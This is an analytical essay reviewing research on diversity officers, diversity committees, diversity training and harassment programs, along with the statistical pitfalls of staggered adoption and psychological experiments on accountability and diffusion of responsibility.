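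A monitor added after a rule was in place improved it as much as one who was there from the start. The combined effect of having both monitors was no greater than the sum of their separate effects. Diversity managers are hard to study in isolation, though, because 77 percent of the workplace-years with a diversity manager were at companies that also held a federal contract.

### Does the officer work through the rules?

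Diversity managers significantly increased the presence of five of the seven underrepresented groups, according to Dobbin and colleagues' estimates: white women, black men and women, Hispanic women and Asian American women. The estimate for Asian American men is positive but not statistically significant, and the one for Hispanic men is slightly negative. Dobbin and colleagues nonetheless write that diversity managers increased the presence of all seven groups.

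When the model includes the interactions, the diversity manager's own coefficient turns significantly negative for five groups, with the odds falling by 15 to 23 percent. This is consistent with the earlier gains, because the coefficient now describes only workplaces that have a diversity manager but none of the five rules (tests, ratings, a grievance procedure, postings and ladders).

Black women's coefficients show how the parts add up. For a workplace that already has ratings, a grievance procedure and job postings, the estimated effect of appointing a diversity manager is:

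−0.163 (the officer alone) + 0.238 (ratings) + 0.137 (grievance procedure) − 0.009 (postings) = 0.203

exp(0.203) − 1 = 0.23, a 23 percent rise in the odds

Without those rules, the same appointment is associated with a 15 percent fall. The officer seems to help by making rules work as intended, which fits Weber's description of an office that combines a specialist with general rules.

The negative coefficient for an officer without rules is mostly an extrapolation from companies that had some of the five rules, so we can't conclude from it that such an officer does harm. Companies had a diversity manager in only 7 percent of workplace-years, and by 2002 more than nine-tenths of companies had performance ratings, one of the five rules, so very few can have had an officer and none of the rules.

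Affirmative action plans and diversity committees did not change the effects of the rules. This is hard to reconcile with a general theory of responsibility structures, because in the 2006 study committees had some of the largest gains and plans seemed to make mentoring and training work better. Committees may help in other ways, such as finding problems in the yearly figures and proposing new programs, but a monthly meeting of department heads is a poor way to check whether a manager gave everyone the same test.

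Actual compliance reviews and lawsuits didn't change how well the rules worked either, though both raised diversity directly. Dobbin and colleagues take this as a sign that managers respond more to the prospect of having to explain themselves than to a past inspection. The same pattern could arise if holding a federal contract changes a company in some way unrelated to inspection, as later work by two of the three researchers suggests.

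### Mandatory and voluntary training

By 2002, 30 percent of the surveyed workplaces gave their managers diversity training, and four-fifths of those made it mandatory. One reason to require attendance is that a voluntary course attracts people who already care about the subject and misses the skeptics. But Kalev and Dobbin argued in a 2020 working paper, *Does Diversity Training Increase Corporate Diversity?*, that managers who must attend a course on discrimination law see it as outside pressure, and resist the goal as well as the course.

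They tested this on 17,499 workplace-years from the same survey, measuring the makeup of management two years after each year of training. The interviewers had asked whether the course was mandatory and whether it covered the law, cultural information about minorities and immigrants, or both. The table gives the change in each group's odds, or "none" where they couldn't distinguish the change from zero.

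| Training for managers | White women | Black men | Black women | Hispanic men | Hispanic women | Asian American men | Asian American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | none | +16% | none | +9% | none | +15% | +16% |
| Mandatory, all courses | none | none | −9% | none | none | none | −7% |
| Mandatory, culture only | +14% | +19% | none | +15% | none | +11% | none |
| Mandatory, law and culture | none | −10% | −13% | none | none | −8% | none |
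| Mandatory, law only | −17% | none | −13% | none | none | none | −17% |

A course's content seems to matter at least as much as whether managers have to attend. Mandatory courses on culture alone did about as well as voluntary ones. Three-quarters of the mandatory courses covered some law, and those had only negative effects on the underrepresented groups. Kalev and Dobbin argue that this counts against some other explanations of why training fails. For example, if courses backfired because talking about stereotypes brings them to mind, the cultural courses should have done worse than the legal ones.

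Monitoring again made a large difference, and a federal contract again did more than a diversity manager. At companies with neither, the odds fell after mandatory training by 8 percent for white women and black men, 17 percent for black women, 18 percent for Asian American men and 20 percent for Asian American women. A federal contract eliminated all of these losses. With a diversity manager, two of the losses disappeared and Hispanic women gained, but the estimates for white women and black women barely changed.

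Some of the estimates are too large to take literally. At companies without either monitor, courses that covered only the law preceded a 39 percent fall in white women's odds of holding a management job. In an average workplace, that would mean a training course cut white women's share of management jobs from 22 to about 15 percent. Only about 50 workplaces had mandatory courses that covered only the law. If they held federal contracts as often as other companies that trained managers, only about 20 had no contract. With so few workplaces, a handful that had other troubles could produce an estimate that large.

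The voluntary courses have a similar problem, since they account for only 2 percent of workplace-years. Companies that make a course voluntary may also be the ones whose managers are willing to attend. White women's odds fell by 8 percent after voluntary training, just short of statistical significance, which would be unexpected if voluntary attendance reliably made training work. The researchers also asked about attendance and content only as of 2002, so they misclassified any company that had changed its course by then. Random errors of that kind would normally make the differences look smaller.

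The working paper also gives a different explanation of why federal contracts help. In 2015 the researchers treated a contract as monitoring, which makes managers careful because an inspector might come. In the working paper, Kalev and Dobbin treat it as a business reason to care about diversity, because the company wants to keep an important client. They likewise treat a diversity manager as a sign that the chief executive is serious about diversity.

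If managers respond to the possibility of being questioned, a company should give its officer access to decisions, but if they respond to the business reason, explaining why the goal matters to the company's customers might work as well. Actual inspections and lawsuits did not improve the programs in either paper, which fits both explanations, and the survey did not measure what managers believed. The evidence that contractors' rules and training worked better is therefore stronger than the evidence that monitoring was the cause.

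Kalev and Dobbin (2024), in *Retooling Career Systems to Fight Workplace Bias*, report newer estimates from workforce data up to 2015. Legal-compliance training again preceded losses of between 5 and 14 percent for five of the seven groups. Training on cultural inclusion preceded gains of 8 to 14 percent for black, Hispanic and Asian American men, but no longer preceded a gain for white women.

Their explanation is that nearly every employer with this kind of course also trained its managers on sexual harassment, and the new analysis links the gains for women to the harassment course. That is plausible, but it shows how hard it is to separate the effects of courses that companies adopt together.

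In the same article, Kalev and Dobbin write that even legalistic training can strengthen the effects of a task force or a diversity manager. The working paper found no significant interaction between law-only courses and diversity managers for any group, but the estimates, based on few workplaces, were too imprecise to rule one out. The case for pairing compliance training with a responsible officer is therefore reasonable but not settled.

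### Harassment programs and training that gives managers a job

The clearest example of useful training comes from research on sexual harassment. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) studied what happened at 805 companies after they introduced harassment grievance procedures, training for managers and training for all employees. Harassment is hard to measure because a good program may lead more people to report it, so the researchers looked at the number of women in management instead, reasoning that harassment often drives women to quit.

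By 2002, 98 percent of the companies had a harassment grievance procedure, 82 percent trained managers and 64 percent trained employees. Earlier surveys of federal workers gave reason to doubt that such programs worked. In 1980, when the programs hardly existed, 42 percent of women reported harassment over the previous two years. By 1987 three-quarters of federal workers had taken a harassment course, but the figure was still 42 percent, and in 1994 it was 44 percent.

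Grievance procedures also did badly, and their results varied with the share of managers who were women. After companies introduced these procedures, Asian American women's share of management fell, and no group's share rose on average. Black, Hispanic and Asian American women's shares fell in workplaces where women held less than 6.7 percent of management jobs. Where women held more than 37.5 percent, these losses disappeared and Hispanic women gained. Dobbin and Kalev suggest that this is because women managers are more likely to believe a complaint and act on it.

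Training employees also did no good on average, and white women's share of management fell after companies introduced it. These courses typically list forbidden behavior and explain the punishments, which treats everyone as a suspect. Earlier experiments found that men who scored high on measures of likelihood to harass often scored even higher after such a course.

Training for managers had much better results. White, black and Asian American women all gained a larger share of management jobs on average. White women's share rose by an estimated 16 percent in workplaces with the fewest women managers, while black, Hispanic and Asian American women each gained 14 to 16 percent in those with the most. In their 2024 article, Kalev and Dobbin put the average gains lower, at 3 to 5 percent for each group of women.

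The researchers compare these courses to bystander training, which teaches people to notice trouble and step in. They cite a study in which soldiers who had taken a bystander course were more likely to report, four months later, that they had intervened to stop sexual assault or stalking. But the researchers didn't know what the companies' courses contained, and they say in the 2024 article that they cannot separate legalistic harassment courses from ones that teach managers to listen and observe.

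Who receives the training may matter as much as what it teaches. Managers who learn to spot signs of harassment and deal with them are given a task and have the authority to do it, while ordinary employees who are shown a list of prohibited acts are given neither. If so, the success of manager training is partly evidence for assigning responsibility, because the course tells particular people that the problem is theirs to handle. The study can't confirm this, since companies did not give both groups the same course.

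Dobbin and Kalev tested whether grievance procedures worked better in companies that also trained managers, and found no effect. They suggest giving victims other places to go, such as an independent ombudsperson who can discuss the options confidentially before anyone files a formal complaint.

Smaller studies also find benefits, usually in what people know and intend. *Testing the effectiveness of interactive training on sexual harassment and assault* reports a quasi-experiment in which field staff at a US state agency took a 90-minute course that let them practice their responses. They knew more about preventing harassment than colleagues who hadn't taken the course and felt more able to prevent it, and both gains lasted several months. Their intentions to act also improved, but by less.

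Safety courses have a similar record. Kalev and Dobbin cite a survey of 80 workplace safety programs, of which 25 changed behavior and 17 reduced injuries. The successful ones tended to use live sessions, small groups and repeated practice, which are expensive and therefore rare in corporate training.

### A randomized test

In all of the company studies, employers chose their own programs, which is a weakness. *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) avoided it by assigning people to courses at random. A large global organization invited 10,983 salaried employees to take a voluntary online course on inclusive leadership. The 3,016 who began it, in 63 countries, received either a course on stereotyping or a control course on active listening and psychological safety. Both took about an hour.

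The treatment course was better than most. Employees read about research on bias at work, took a test of their own associations between gender and careers, and practiced ways to avoid stereotyping in realistic situations. At the end of the session, those who took the course expressed more support for women, by 0.15 standard deviations, and were more willing to admit that they were as biased as other people, by 0.22 standard deviations.

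The researchers measured behavior later, through workplace programs with no visible link to the course. Three weeks after recruitment for the training ended, the organization invited employees to name up to five colleagues to mentor over coffee. At six weeks it asked them to nominate a colleague for excellence, and at 14 weeks it asked whether they would spend 15 minutes on the phone with a new hire. The training had no detectable overall effect on the number of women they chose to mentor or nominate, or on their willingness to talk to a woman rather than a man.

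Some groups did change their behavior. Among women in the United States, the course led to one more woman being invited for coffee for every five participants, largely because these women sought advice from more senior colleagues. The course also increased nominations of racial minorities in the United States, but the increase came from minority employees, not white ones. Chang and colleagues point out that these groups are not the ones such courses usually aim to change.

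The attitude results are less reliable than the behavioral ones. The survey came right after the lesson, when participants could easily guess the desired answer, and almost a quarter had dropped out by then. The researchers found no sign of a backlash, but they had tested a voluntary course in an organization where attitudes toward women were already fairly favorable. So we can't conclude much from the experiment about whether mandatory legal courses do harm.

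The experiment raises doubts about the gains that Kalev and Dobbin found after companies introduced voluntary training. If a well-designed voluntary course hardly changes what most people do, the 16 percent rise in black men's odds is probably partly due to the kind of company that offers one. The experiment didn't measure promotions, and a longer course might have done more. Still, it is the only one of these studies in which the trained and comparison groups differ only by chance and in the content of their course.

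### The end of federal contractor monitoring

The Labor Department office that inspected federal contractors in these studies has since lost the power to inspect for race and sex discrimination. President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, the 1965 order that gave it that power, on January 21, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confounds Contractors in Weakening DOL Anti-Bias Office* (2025) reported that this affected tens of thousands of companies, with contracts worth $769.5 billion.

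The Labor Department then told its Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) to "cease and desist all investigative and enforcement activity" under the old order, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Ordered to Stop All Enforcement Activity and Close Open Audits*. The office had until January 31 to tell companies under review that it had closed the part based on that order. It suspended the parts on disability and veterans, which rest on separate laws.

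The regulations took longer to remove. OFCCP rescinded them in a final rule, *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, effective October 26, 2026. According to the law firm Ogletree, the department's new rules also drop the goal that people with disabilities make up 7 percent of a contractor's workforce, but make only technical amendments to the rules on veterans. Contractors must still obey the Civil Rights Act, and employees can still sue, but the agency no longer reviews contractors' promotions for compliance with affirmative action obligations.

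Companies should therefore be cautious about applying the contractor results today. A firm that kept its job tests because they seemed harmless under federal oversight no longer has that oversight. If Dobbin and colleagues are right about monitoring, the representation of women and minorities at such firms should gradually decline, and firms that rely on performance ratings, job postings and job ladders should see less of a decline if they keep a diversity manager. Researchers will have trouble isolating this effect, because many companies may also change their diversity programs in response to the same shift in federal policy.

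## Have other researchers found that appointing someone works?

Most of the favorable evidence on responsibility structures comes from one survey of companies and one group of researchers. A separate team studied a similar appointment, the chief diversity officer at American universities, and found no effect on whom the universities hire. Organizations' reasons for making these appointments can distort the estimates in either direction, so it helps to look at those reasons before deciding whether the two results conflict.

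### Why organizations appoint someone when they do

Organizations choose when to appoint someone, and they often do it when they are already changing. Dobbin, Kim and Kalev (2011), in *You Can't Always Get What You Need*, followed 816 firms over 23 years to see what led them to adopt six diversity programs. Outside pressure and advocates inside the firm, such as women managers, made adoption more likely, but a lack of diversity in the workforce did not.

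If women managers push for the appointment, companies will tend to appoint officers when the number of women in management is already rising, which makes an officer's effect harder to estimate. The same women may also recruit and mentor other women, whether or not the company has an officer. Fixed effects do not remove the influence of such a recent increase. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption, called parallel trends, that companies with a new officer would otherwise have changed at the same pace as the rest. The fake-event checks in the 2006 study are evidence against a long-running earlier trend, but not against a change that began in the same year as the appointment.

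The bias can also run the other way. In *Targets of Opportunity*, James Baron, Brian Mittman and Andrew Newman (1991) studied how quickly California state agencies integrated men's and women's jobs between 1979 and 1985. They did not find that formal equal opportunity programs sped up integration. But agencies criticized for slow progress may be more likely to adopt a program, and their existing problems could then make the program look useless or even harmful.

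### How staggered adoption can mislead

The 2006 and 2015 studies have a second problem, which would remain even if companies chose their dates at random. They used fixed effects for both companies and years, a combination called two-way fixed effects. When companies adopt a program in different years, this method partly compares new adopters with companies that adopted earlier. If the program's effect is still growing at the earlier adopters, the method treats that growth as a background trend and subtracts it from the estimated effect.

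Suppose women hold 20 percent of management jobs at two companies. Suppose also that appointing an officer raises their share by 2 percentage points in the first year and a total of 6 points by the second year, and that nothing else changes.

| Company | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoints an officer in year 2 | 20% | 22% | 26% |
| Appoints an officer in year 3 | 20% | 20% | 22% |

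The two-way estimate averages two comparisons:

early company's gain in year 2, minus the late company's: 2 − 0 = +2

late company's gain in year 3, minus the early company's: 2 − 4 = −2

estimate: (2 − 2) / 2 = 0

The true effect, averaged over the three company-years with an officer, is (2 + 6 + 2) / 3, or 3.3 points. Both companies benefited, but the method's estimate is zero. The method can also overestimate the effect. If the early company had slipped back to 20 percent in year 3, the estimate would be 3 points and the true average only 1.3.

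The error is smaller when the data include companies that never adopt the program, because they provide a comparison that the program has not affected. If the first example included eight more companies that never appoint an officer and stay at 20 percent, the estimate would rise from zero to 2.8 points, fairly close to the truth. Diversity committees and full-time diversity staff are roughly in this situation, since most workplaces in the 2006 study still had neither by 2002. The error could be larger for performance ratings, which nearly all companies had by then, and for the 2006 check that left out companies that never adopted a program.

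Newer methods avoid the problem by comparing adopters only with organizations that have not adopted yet. Nobody appears to have published a re-estimate of the 2006 or 2015 results using these methods. Dobbin and Kalev's 2022 reanalysis gives each workplace its own trend, but this doesn't solve the problem and can absorb part of an effect that builds up gradually. My guess is that the gains from committees and staff would survive a re-estimate.

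### Chief diversity officers at universities

The main independent test is *The Impact of Chief Diversity Officers on Diverse Faculty Hiring* (2018), by Bradley, Garven and two other economists at Baylor University. They studied 462 American universities with at least 4,000 undergraduates from 2001 to 2016, and counted only diversity officers at the level of vice president or higher. No public source listed when universities had created these posts, so a web-scraping company searched for the dates, and then a co-author and a research assistant each repeated the search. The share of universities with such an officer rose from 5 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2016.

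Bradley and colleagues related the share of each year's new hires who were black, Hispanic, Native American or Pacific Islander to whether the university had an officer the year before, when departments would have been choosing the candidates. They used university and year fixed effects, and controlled for recent changes in the makeup of students, faculty and administrators and in the number of student applications.

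The table shows their estimates in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors. For comparison, the last column shows what a 14 percent rise in the odds would look like, which was the gain for black men in management after companies in the 2006 study appointed full-time diversity staff.

| New hires | Average minority share | Estimated change with an officer | 95% interval | Change if odds rose 14% |
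|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty off the tenure track | 11.3% | +0.8 | −0.6 to +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Tenure-track faculty | 10.7% | −0.6 | −1.8 to +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Tenured faculty | 10.6% | −2.4 | −5.3 to +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Administrators | 16.8% | +1.2 | −1.3 to +3.8 | +1.9 |

All four intervals include zero. The intervals for tenure-track and tenured faculty exclude a gain as large as the one found in 2006, but those for the other two groups do not, so an officer could have helped those groups as much as diversity staff did at companies. Leaving out historically black universities, which rarely had such an officer, changes the results little.

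The comparison is lenient because the 2006 study measured everyone in management, while Bradley and colleagues measured only new hires. If half of a university's faculty turns over after it appoints an officer, raising the minority share of the whole faculty by 1.3 points requires a rise of about 2.6 points among new hires, unless the university also gets better at keeping minority faculty. By that standard, the intervals exclude a gain as large as the 2006 study's for all three faculty groups. The researchers could not estimate from the federal data how many people left, so their results would not reflect any improvement in retention.

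*The impact of chief diversity officers on diverse faculty hiring* (Bradley, Garven and colleagues, 2022), the published version, extends the data to 2019 and reports that the intervals around the immediate effect "tightly contain zero". The estimated effects were still small and statistically insignificant within four years of the post's creation. The article also cites a 2021 paper by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna, who developed one of the newer methods for estimating effects when institutions adopt a policy at different times.

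In the working paper, Bradley and colleagues cautioned that their result "should not be interpreted as an argument that an effect does not exist." That is right as a general rule, especially for tenured faculty and administrators, where the intervals are wide. But for tenure-track hiring, the interval is narrow and around zero, which is more informative than simply failing to find an effect. It is good evidence that creating the post did not, on average, produce a large and rapid change.

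### Why universities created the post

Bradley and colleagues also found that slower growth in student applications predicted the appointment of an officer, while recent changes in faculty diversity did not. They mention bad publicity as one possible reason for the slowdown. This is some evidence that universities created the post when they had a problem, which could make any benefit of the post harder to detect.

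To deal with this, they tried an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a university has an officer but has no other connection to its hiring. Their variable was the share of other leading research universities with an officer, on the theory that universities copy their peers. With this method, and excluding historically black universities, the minority share of tenured faculty hires was 5.6 percentage points lower at universities with an officer, a statistically significant difference.

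That alarming figure should be given very little weight. If universities copy each other, more officers elsewhere should make an appointment more likely, but the estimated relationship is strongly negative, with a coefficient of −112. This is probably because each university is left out of its own peer count. The sample has 147 leading research universities. If 73 of them have an officer, a university with one has 72 officers among its 146 peers, and a university without one has 73. Once the year effects remove the national trend, only this difference remains, so the instrument mostly reflects whether the university itself has an officer and can't correct for its reasons for appointing one.

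The raw figures are no better as evidence of harm. Universities without a chief diversity officer had a higher share of minority faculty throughout the period, and the gap grew from 0.4 percentage points in 2001 to 3.3 in 2016. But more universities created the post during those years, so the gap may have grown only because of which universities switched groups.

### Can both results be right?

The most important difference may be what each study compares. American universities had equal opportunity offices long before they had chief diversity officers, so a university that created the executive post was often adding a senior title to work that someone already did. The 2006 study measured the effect of having any full-time diversity staff. Assigning the work to someone could therefore help an organization a lot, even if making that person a vice president adds very little.

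Power over hiring could matter just as much. At most universities, the professors in a department choose their own colleagues because they know the field and value their autonomy. Bradley and colleagues suggest that an officer in the president's cabinet may have very little influence on those choices, which would fit Weber's point about authority. Unlike the diversity manager at the Massachusetts electronics company, a university vice president may learn of a hire only after the department has voted.

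In *Are universities doing the wrong things to promote diversity?*, Ellis (2024) reports that the Harvard Kennedy School set up an appointments committee to hold its search committees to account. Iris Bohnet, an economist there, says the school has made progress. But the school also gave search committees guidelines for reducing bias, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

Universities also hire from a limited pool. In 2016, underrepresented minorities earned 14.1 percent of the PhDs awarded to US citizens and permanent residents, and made up 11.6 percent of the new tenure-track faculty in the sample. Their share of PhDs ranged from 6.4 percent in physics and astronomy to 23.1 percent in education. If most universities are competing for the same candidates, having a diligent officer at each one will barely change the total number of minority faculty hired.

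If officers made no difference only because minority candidates were scarce, a university with an officer should still do better than its rivals at hiring them. Bradley and colleagues tested this by comparing the number of minority candidates each university hired with the number expected by chance at the national rate. Officers made no detectable difference on this measure either, so scarcity can't be the only reason.

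Edelman and Petterson found in *Symbols and Substance in Organizational Response to Civil Rights Law* (1999) that equal opportunity offices helped through recruitment. Any such gain from chief diversity officers should appear in Bradley and colleagues' estimates, because, unlike the 2006 study, theirs did not control for recruitment programs. They found no clear gain, so either the officers did not expand recruitment much, or the recruitment did not change whom departments hired.

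The period may also matter. The company data begin in 1971, when federal inspectors were demanding specific changes, while most universities created their executive posts after 2001. Many of the later appointments followed campus protests over race in the 2015–16 academic year. The share of universities with a chief diversity officer rose by almost 20 percentage points from 2015 to 2019 (Baker and Koedel, 2024). A university president who needs to answer protesters quickly has a reason to announce a vice president whether or not the post has any power. Bradley and colleagues raise this possibility but could not tell sincere appointments from ones meant to appease critics.

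Finally, the 2006 estimates can cover decades of a program, while the 2022 university estimates cover the first four years. An officer who spends those four years collecting data and building relationships with deans might have an effect later, but the 2018 estimates, which average over every year with an officer, give no sign of one.

### Newer evidence to 2026

If officers simply worked in companies but not in universities, they should also look ineffective in other university data. Dobbin and Kalev's own university research, which they have not published in full, suggests that officers are effective there. *Do Faculty Diversity Programs Work?* (Dobbin, Kalev and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides from a talk in The Hague, combines federal faculty data for 1993 to 2015 with a survey of 605 colleges and universities. The talk contrasted the worst practices with the best, and the slides list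 diversity managers under the heading "Make Faculty Accountable".

Unlike Bradley and colleagues, they tested the effect of any diversity staff or department, not only executives, and they measured each group's share of all tenured faculty, which reflects promotion and retention as well as hiring. Both teams could be right if ordinary diversity offices help people stay and advance while executive titles do little for recruitment. Dobbin told Ellis in 2024 that results from 670 universities resembled the corporate ones. NIAS, a Dutch institute where Dobbin was a fellow, reports that his team also has career histories for more than 10,000 faculty members, which could help separate effects on hiring from effects on retention.

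More recently, Dobbin and Kalev have emphasized other measures. In *The challenge of building a diverse faculty* (2025), they write that the same kinds of policies help at universities as at companies, and recommend broader recruitment, a mentor for every new assistant professor, and support for people with families. They don't mention diversity officers, but this may reflect politics more than data, because the article is about measures that opponents of diversity programs are not attacking. Still, the article doesn't provide a second confirmed case of officers working.

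Other university studies add little support. *The impact of hiring chief diversity officers on college student diversity*, a 2018 Baylor thesis covering more than 500 colleges, found no strong positive effect on student diversity. Officers have less influence over student diversity than over faculty hiring, since students decide where to apply and enroll.

*The Effect of Diversity Statements in Faculty Hiring*, a new paper by Dhameja and Slichter, examines a rule that needs no officer, the requirement at some universities that applicants for economics jobs describe their contributions to diversity. Using job postings from 2014 to 2024 and methods designed for staggered adoption, they found no measurable effect on the racial makeup of new faculty. Their main estimate for Hispanic hires is a rise of 2 percentage points, with an interval from about −9 to +13, so the study can't rule out large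 effects in either direction. It also doesn't show whether officers work better than rules.

A better test may come from universities that lose their diversity offices. *Resegregating the Academy* (2026), based on 103 interviews with faculty in 38 states, describes how state legislatures and then the federal government have moved to dismantle diversity programs since 2021. When a legislature decides when an office closes, the timing depends less on the university's own plans, which reduces the selection problem. But these laws often target recruitment, mentoring and diversity offices together, so researchers will again struggle to isolate the officer's effect.

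### Are these studies measuring the right thing?

All of this research evaluates diversity programs by counting people. In *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard?*, Plitmann argues that this approach misunderstands what the programs are for. In the 1978 *Bakke* case, the US Supreme Court allowed universities to consider race in admissions to create a varied student body, but not to remedy discrimination in society at large. Race became one kind of variety among many, alongside things like travel and unusual talents. Companies then adopted this idea of diversity. Plitmann argues that a company can follow it sincerely without employing more black managers, so researchers who call the program a failure are blaming the company for a limitation in the law.

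Plitmann also objects to the measure itself, borrowing the legal scholar Nancy Leong's distinction between "thin" and "thick" versions of diversity. A thin measure counts how many people from each group an organization employs, while a thick one would also cover whether they work in segregated jobs and how colleagues treat them. A company could improve its count by hiring a few black managers who come from wealthy families or immigrated recently, without helping African Americans with fewer advantages. If there are very few of them, the new hires may be tokens with little chance of changing anything.

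The first objection is weaker against the 2006 study than against diversity programs in general. Affirmative action plans, the most common responsibility structure in that study, come from federal rules that required numerical goals years before *Bakke*. Counting managers is a fair test of these plans because their stated purpose was to change those numbers. Plitmann also acknowledges that the Supreme Court never directly addressed the diversity rationale in its employment cases. A program's effect on promotions is also worth knowing regardless of what its designers intended.

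She also uses her argument to explain why diversity programs fail, but she reports that the same researchers found task forces and affirmative action managers effective. If the legal idea of diversity made real change impossible, those structures should have failed too.

The objection to counting is harder to answer. A larger share of management jobs is a real gain, because those jobs bring pay and authority, and a company with no black managers clearly has not integrated its management. But the federal reports don't show whether a new manager runs a division or has a title and no staff. Researchers would need data on pay, duties, promotions and turnover to tell how much the appointment changed for that manager or for other employees.

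## Why would naming someone change what others do?

Federal workforce reports show who became a manager, but not what the person who chose them was thinking. So we can't learn from the studies of companies and universities why appointing an officer would change a colleague's decision. Psychologists and economists have tested several possible reasons in experiments, and one of them should worry anyone who accepts such an appointment.

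### Competing for attention

The simplest explanation is that busy managers neglect a goal when nobody checks their progress on it. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly relied on this explanation in 2006 but did not test it directly.

Good evidence shows that people pursue the targets somebody measures, even at their employer's expense. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes the food company H. J. Heinz, where division managers got bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, which cost the company money. People with a target like that are likely to neglect a goal that nobody measures.

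But this explains only why the officer would work on the goal. If line managers keep their quotas and never hear from the officer, they have no more reason to think about fair promotion than before. The argument also fits diversity committees badly. Their members had other jobs, yet women made larger gains after companies set up committees than after they appointed full-time staff. Perhaps a monthly meeting is enough to bring the subject to the attention of the people who decide promotions.

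### Tasks that belong to everyone

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person in a group to do less because someone else could act. The classic demonstration is *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. The students then heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure, which was actually a recording. Before the seizure ended, 85 percent of students who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were.

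These numbers describe each bystander's chance of helping, not the victim's chance of getting help. If five real bystanders each had a 31 percent chance of acting, and decided independently, then:

chance that at least one helps = 1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84

With two bystanders who each have a 62 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 0.86. By this rough calculation, the victim is about equally likely to get help in all three cases, because a larger group has more potential helpers. Real bystanders can usually see each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but the example shows why the experiment doesn't prove that shared tasks go undone. Relying on volunteers probably fails for tasks like checking a company's promotions, which someone has to keep doing year after year, rather than for emergencies, where one person has to help once.

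*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports a workplace experiment at a technology company where programmers check each other's code changes. A programmer who doesn't know the best reviewer can send a change to a whole team. The researchers split 12,500 programmers evenly between two conditions. In one, when a change was assigned only to a team, the system also named one person, picked at random from the top three recommended reviewers. The researchers concluded that naming someone largely removed the bystander effect.

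One developer objected that a named reviewer would neglect other reviews. Encouragingly, the researchers checked the changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant difference in how long those took.

In this experiment, the system had also selected the reviewer as suitable, so part of the benefit may have come from a better match. An officer responsible for fair promotion also has a much harder job than a reviewer, who can finish the work alone, because the officer succeeds only if other people decide differently. Diffusion of responsibility can't fully explain what happens in companies either, because it implies that a committee should do worse than a single officer, and the 2006 results don't show that.

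### Having to explain a decision

An officer who asks "why this person?" could change a decision without having the power to make it. Psychologists study this effect as accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and reports many desirable effects on individual decisions. But Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran some of the best-known experiments, told Government Executive in 2017 that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

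Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. It helps most when people learn, before making a decision, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose preferred answer they don't know. The audience should also care more about how they reached the decision than about how it turned out.

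Suppose a manager has to choose whom to promote and justify the choice to a colleague. If the manager knows the colleague likes internal candidates, the easiest course is to pick one and give the expected reason. If the manager doesn't know the colleague's views, they have to imagine the likely objections and check the choice against them. But if the manager has already announced the choice, they will put most of their effort into defending it.

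Accountability had both good and bad effects in the experiments that Tetlock and Mellers review. In some, accountable people estimated probabilities more accurately and took contrary evidence more seriously. In others, they stuck with failing investments, gave weight to irrelevant details or avoided risk indiscriminately. Hall (2015) adds increased age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations to the harms. *Do the Right Thing* studied account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It reports that accountability could lead them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

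Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, usually with students, who tend to react more strongly to accountability than professionals do. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports an experiment with professionals as well. Participants in the Netherlands read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt semipublic organization, and half of the pieces suggested that its chief executive had mismanaged it. The participants then judged the case from memory and gave their reasons.

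In the first two samples, of 86 students and 77 regulators, some participants read in their instructions that someone would assess their judgments. This made no difference, and conversations afterward suggested that some people had missed or disregarded it. In a third sample, of 85 judges and legal professionals, the researchers told some participants that they would have to explain themselves face to face to peers and professors. Those participants remembered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes, but they were no better at weighing the two sides.

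The samples differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using a written notice instead of a meeting. Still, any organization that puts an officer's name in a policy document and expects people to behave differently runs the risk that they may not have noticed the name.

An officer doesn't necessarily need the power to punish. Schillemans and Aleksovska ran an experiment on 761 decisions by administrative leaders in Denmark. The leaders were accountable to someone who could not penalize them, and a combination of external incentives and their relationship with that person explained their decisions. If that carries over to real decisions, an officer without formal sanctions can influence managers who want to stay on good terms with the officer.

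It is less clear whether an organization should judge people by their reasoning (process accountability) or by their results (outcome accountability). Results are hard to use when the job is to prevent something. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, note that a correct warning may lead officials to prevent the event, which makes the warning look mistaken. The weakness of process accountability, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, is that people learn to look rigorous. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, see blind spots in the research favoring process. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes forecasting research in which the two kinds complemented each other when conditions were changing and moderately unpredictable.

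These conditions fit the company studies only partly. The diversity manager at the Massachusetts electronics company asked about a promotion before the job was filled, as Lerner and Tetlock would advise, but every manager knew what a diversity manager wanted. Some of the gains may have come from conformity. Conformity isn't a problem if the company wants more women in management and the officer shares that goal, but it is a serious problem when nobody knows the right answer, because colleagues will then supply the arguments the officer wants to hear.

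### A company that made managers explain pay

The best-known field study of accountability inside a single firm, *Accounting for the Gap* (Castilla, 2015), analyzed raises for almost 9,000 employees of a large private company. The company based raises on performance ratings, but women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States got smaller raises than US-born white men with the same rating, job, work unit and manager.

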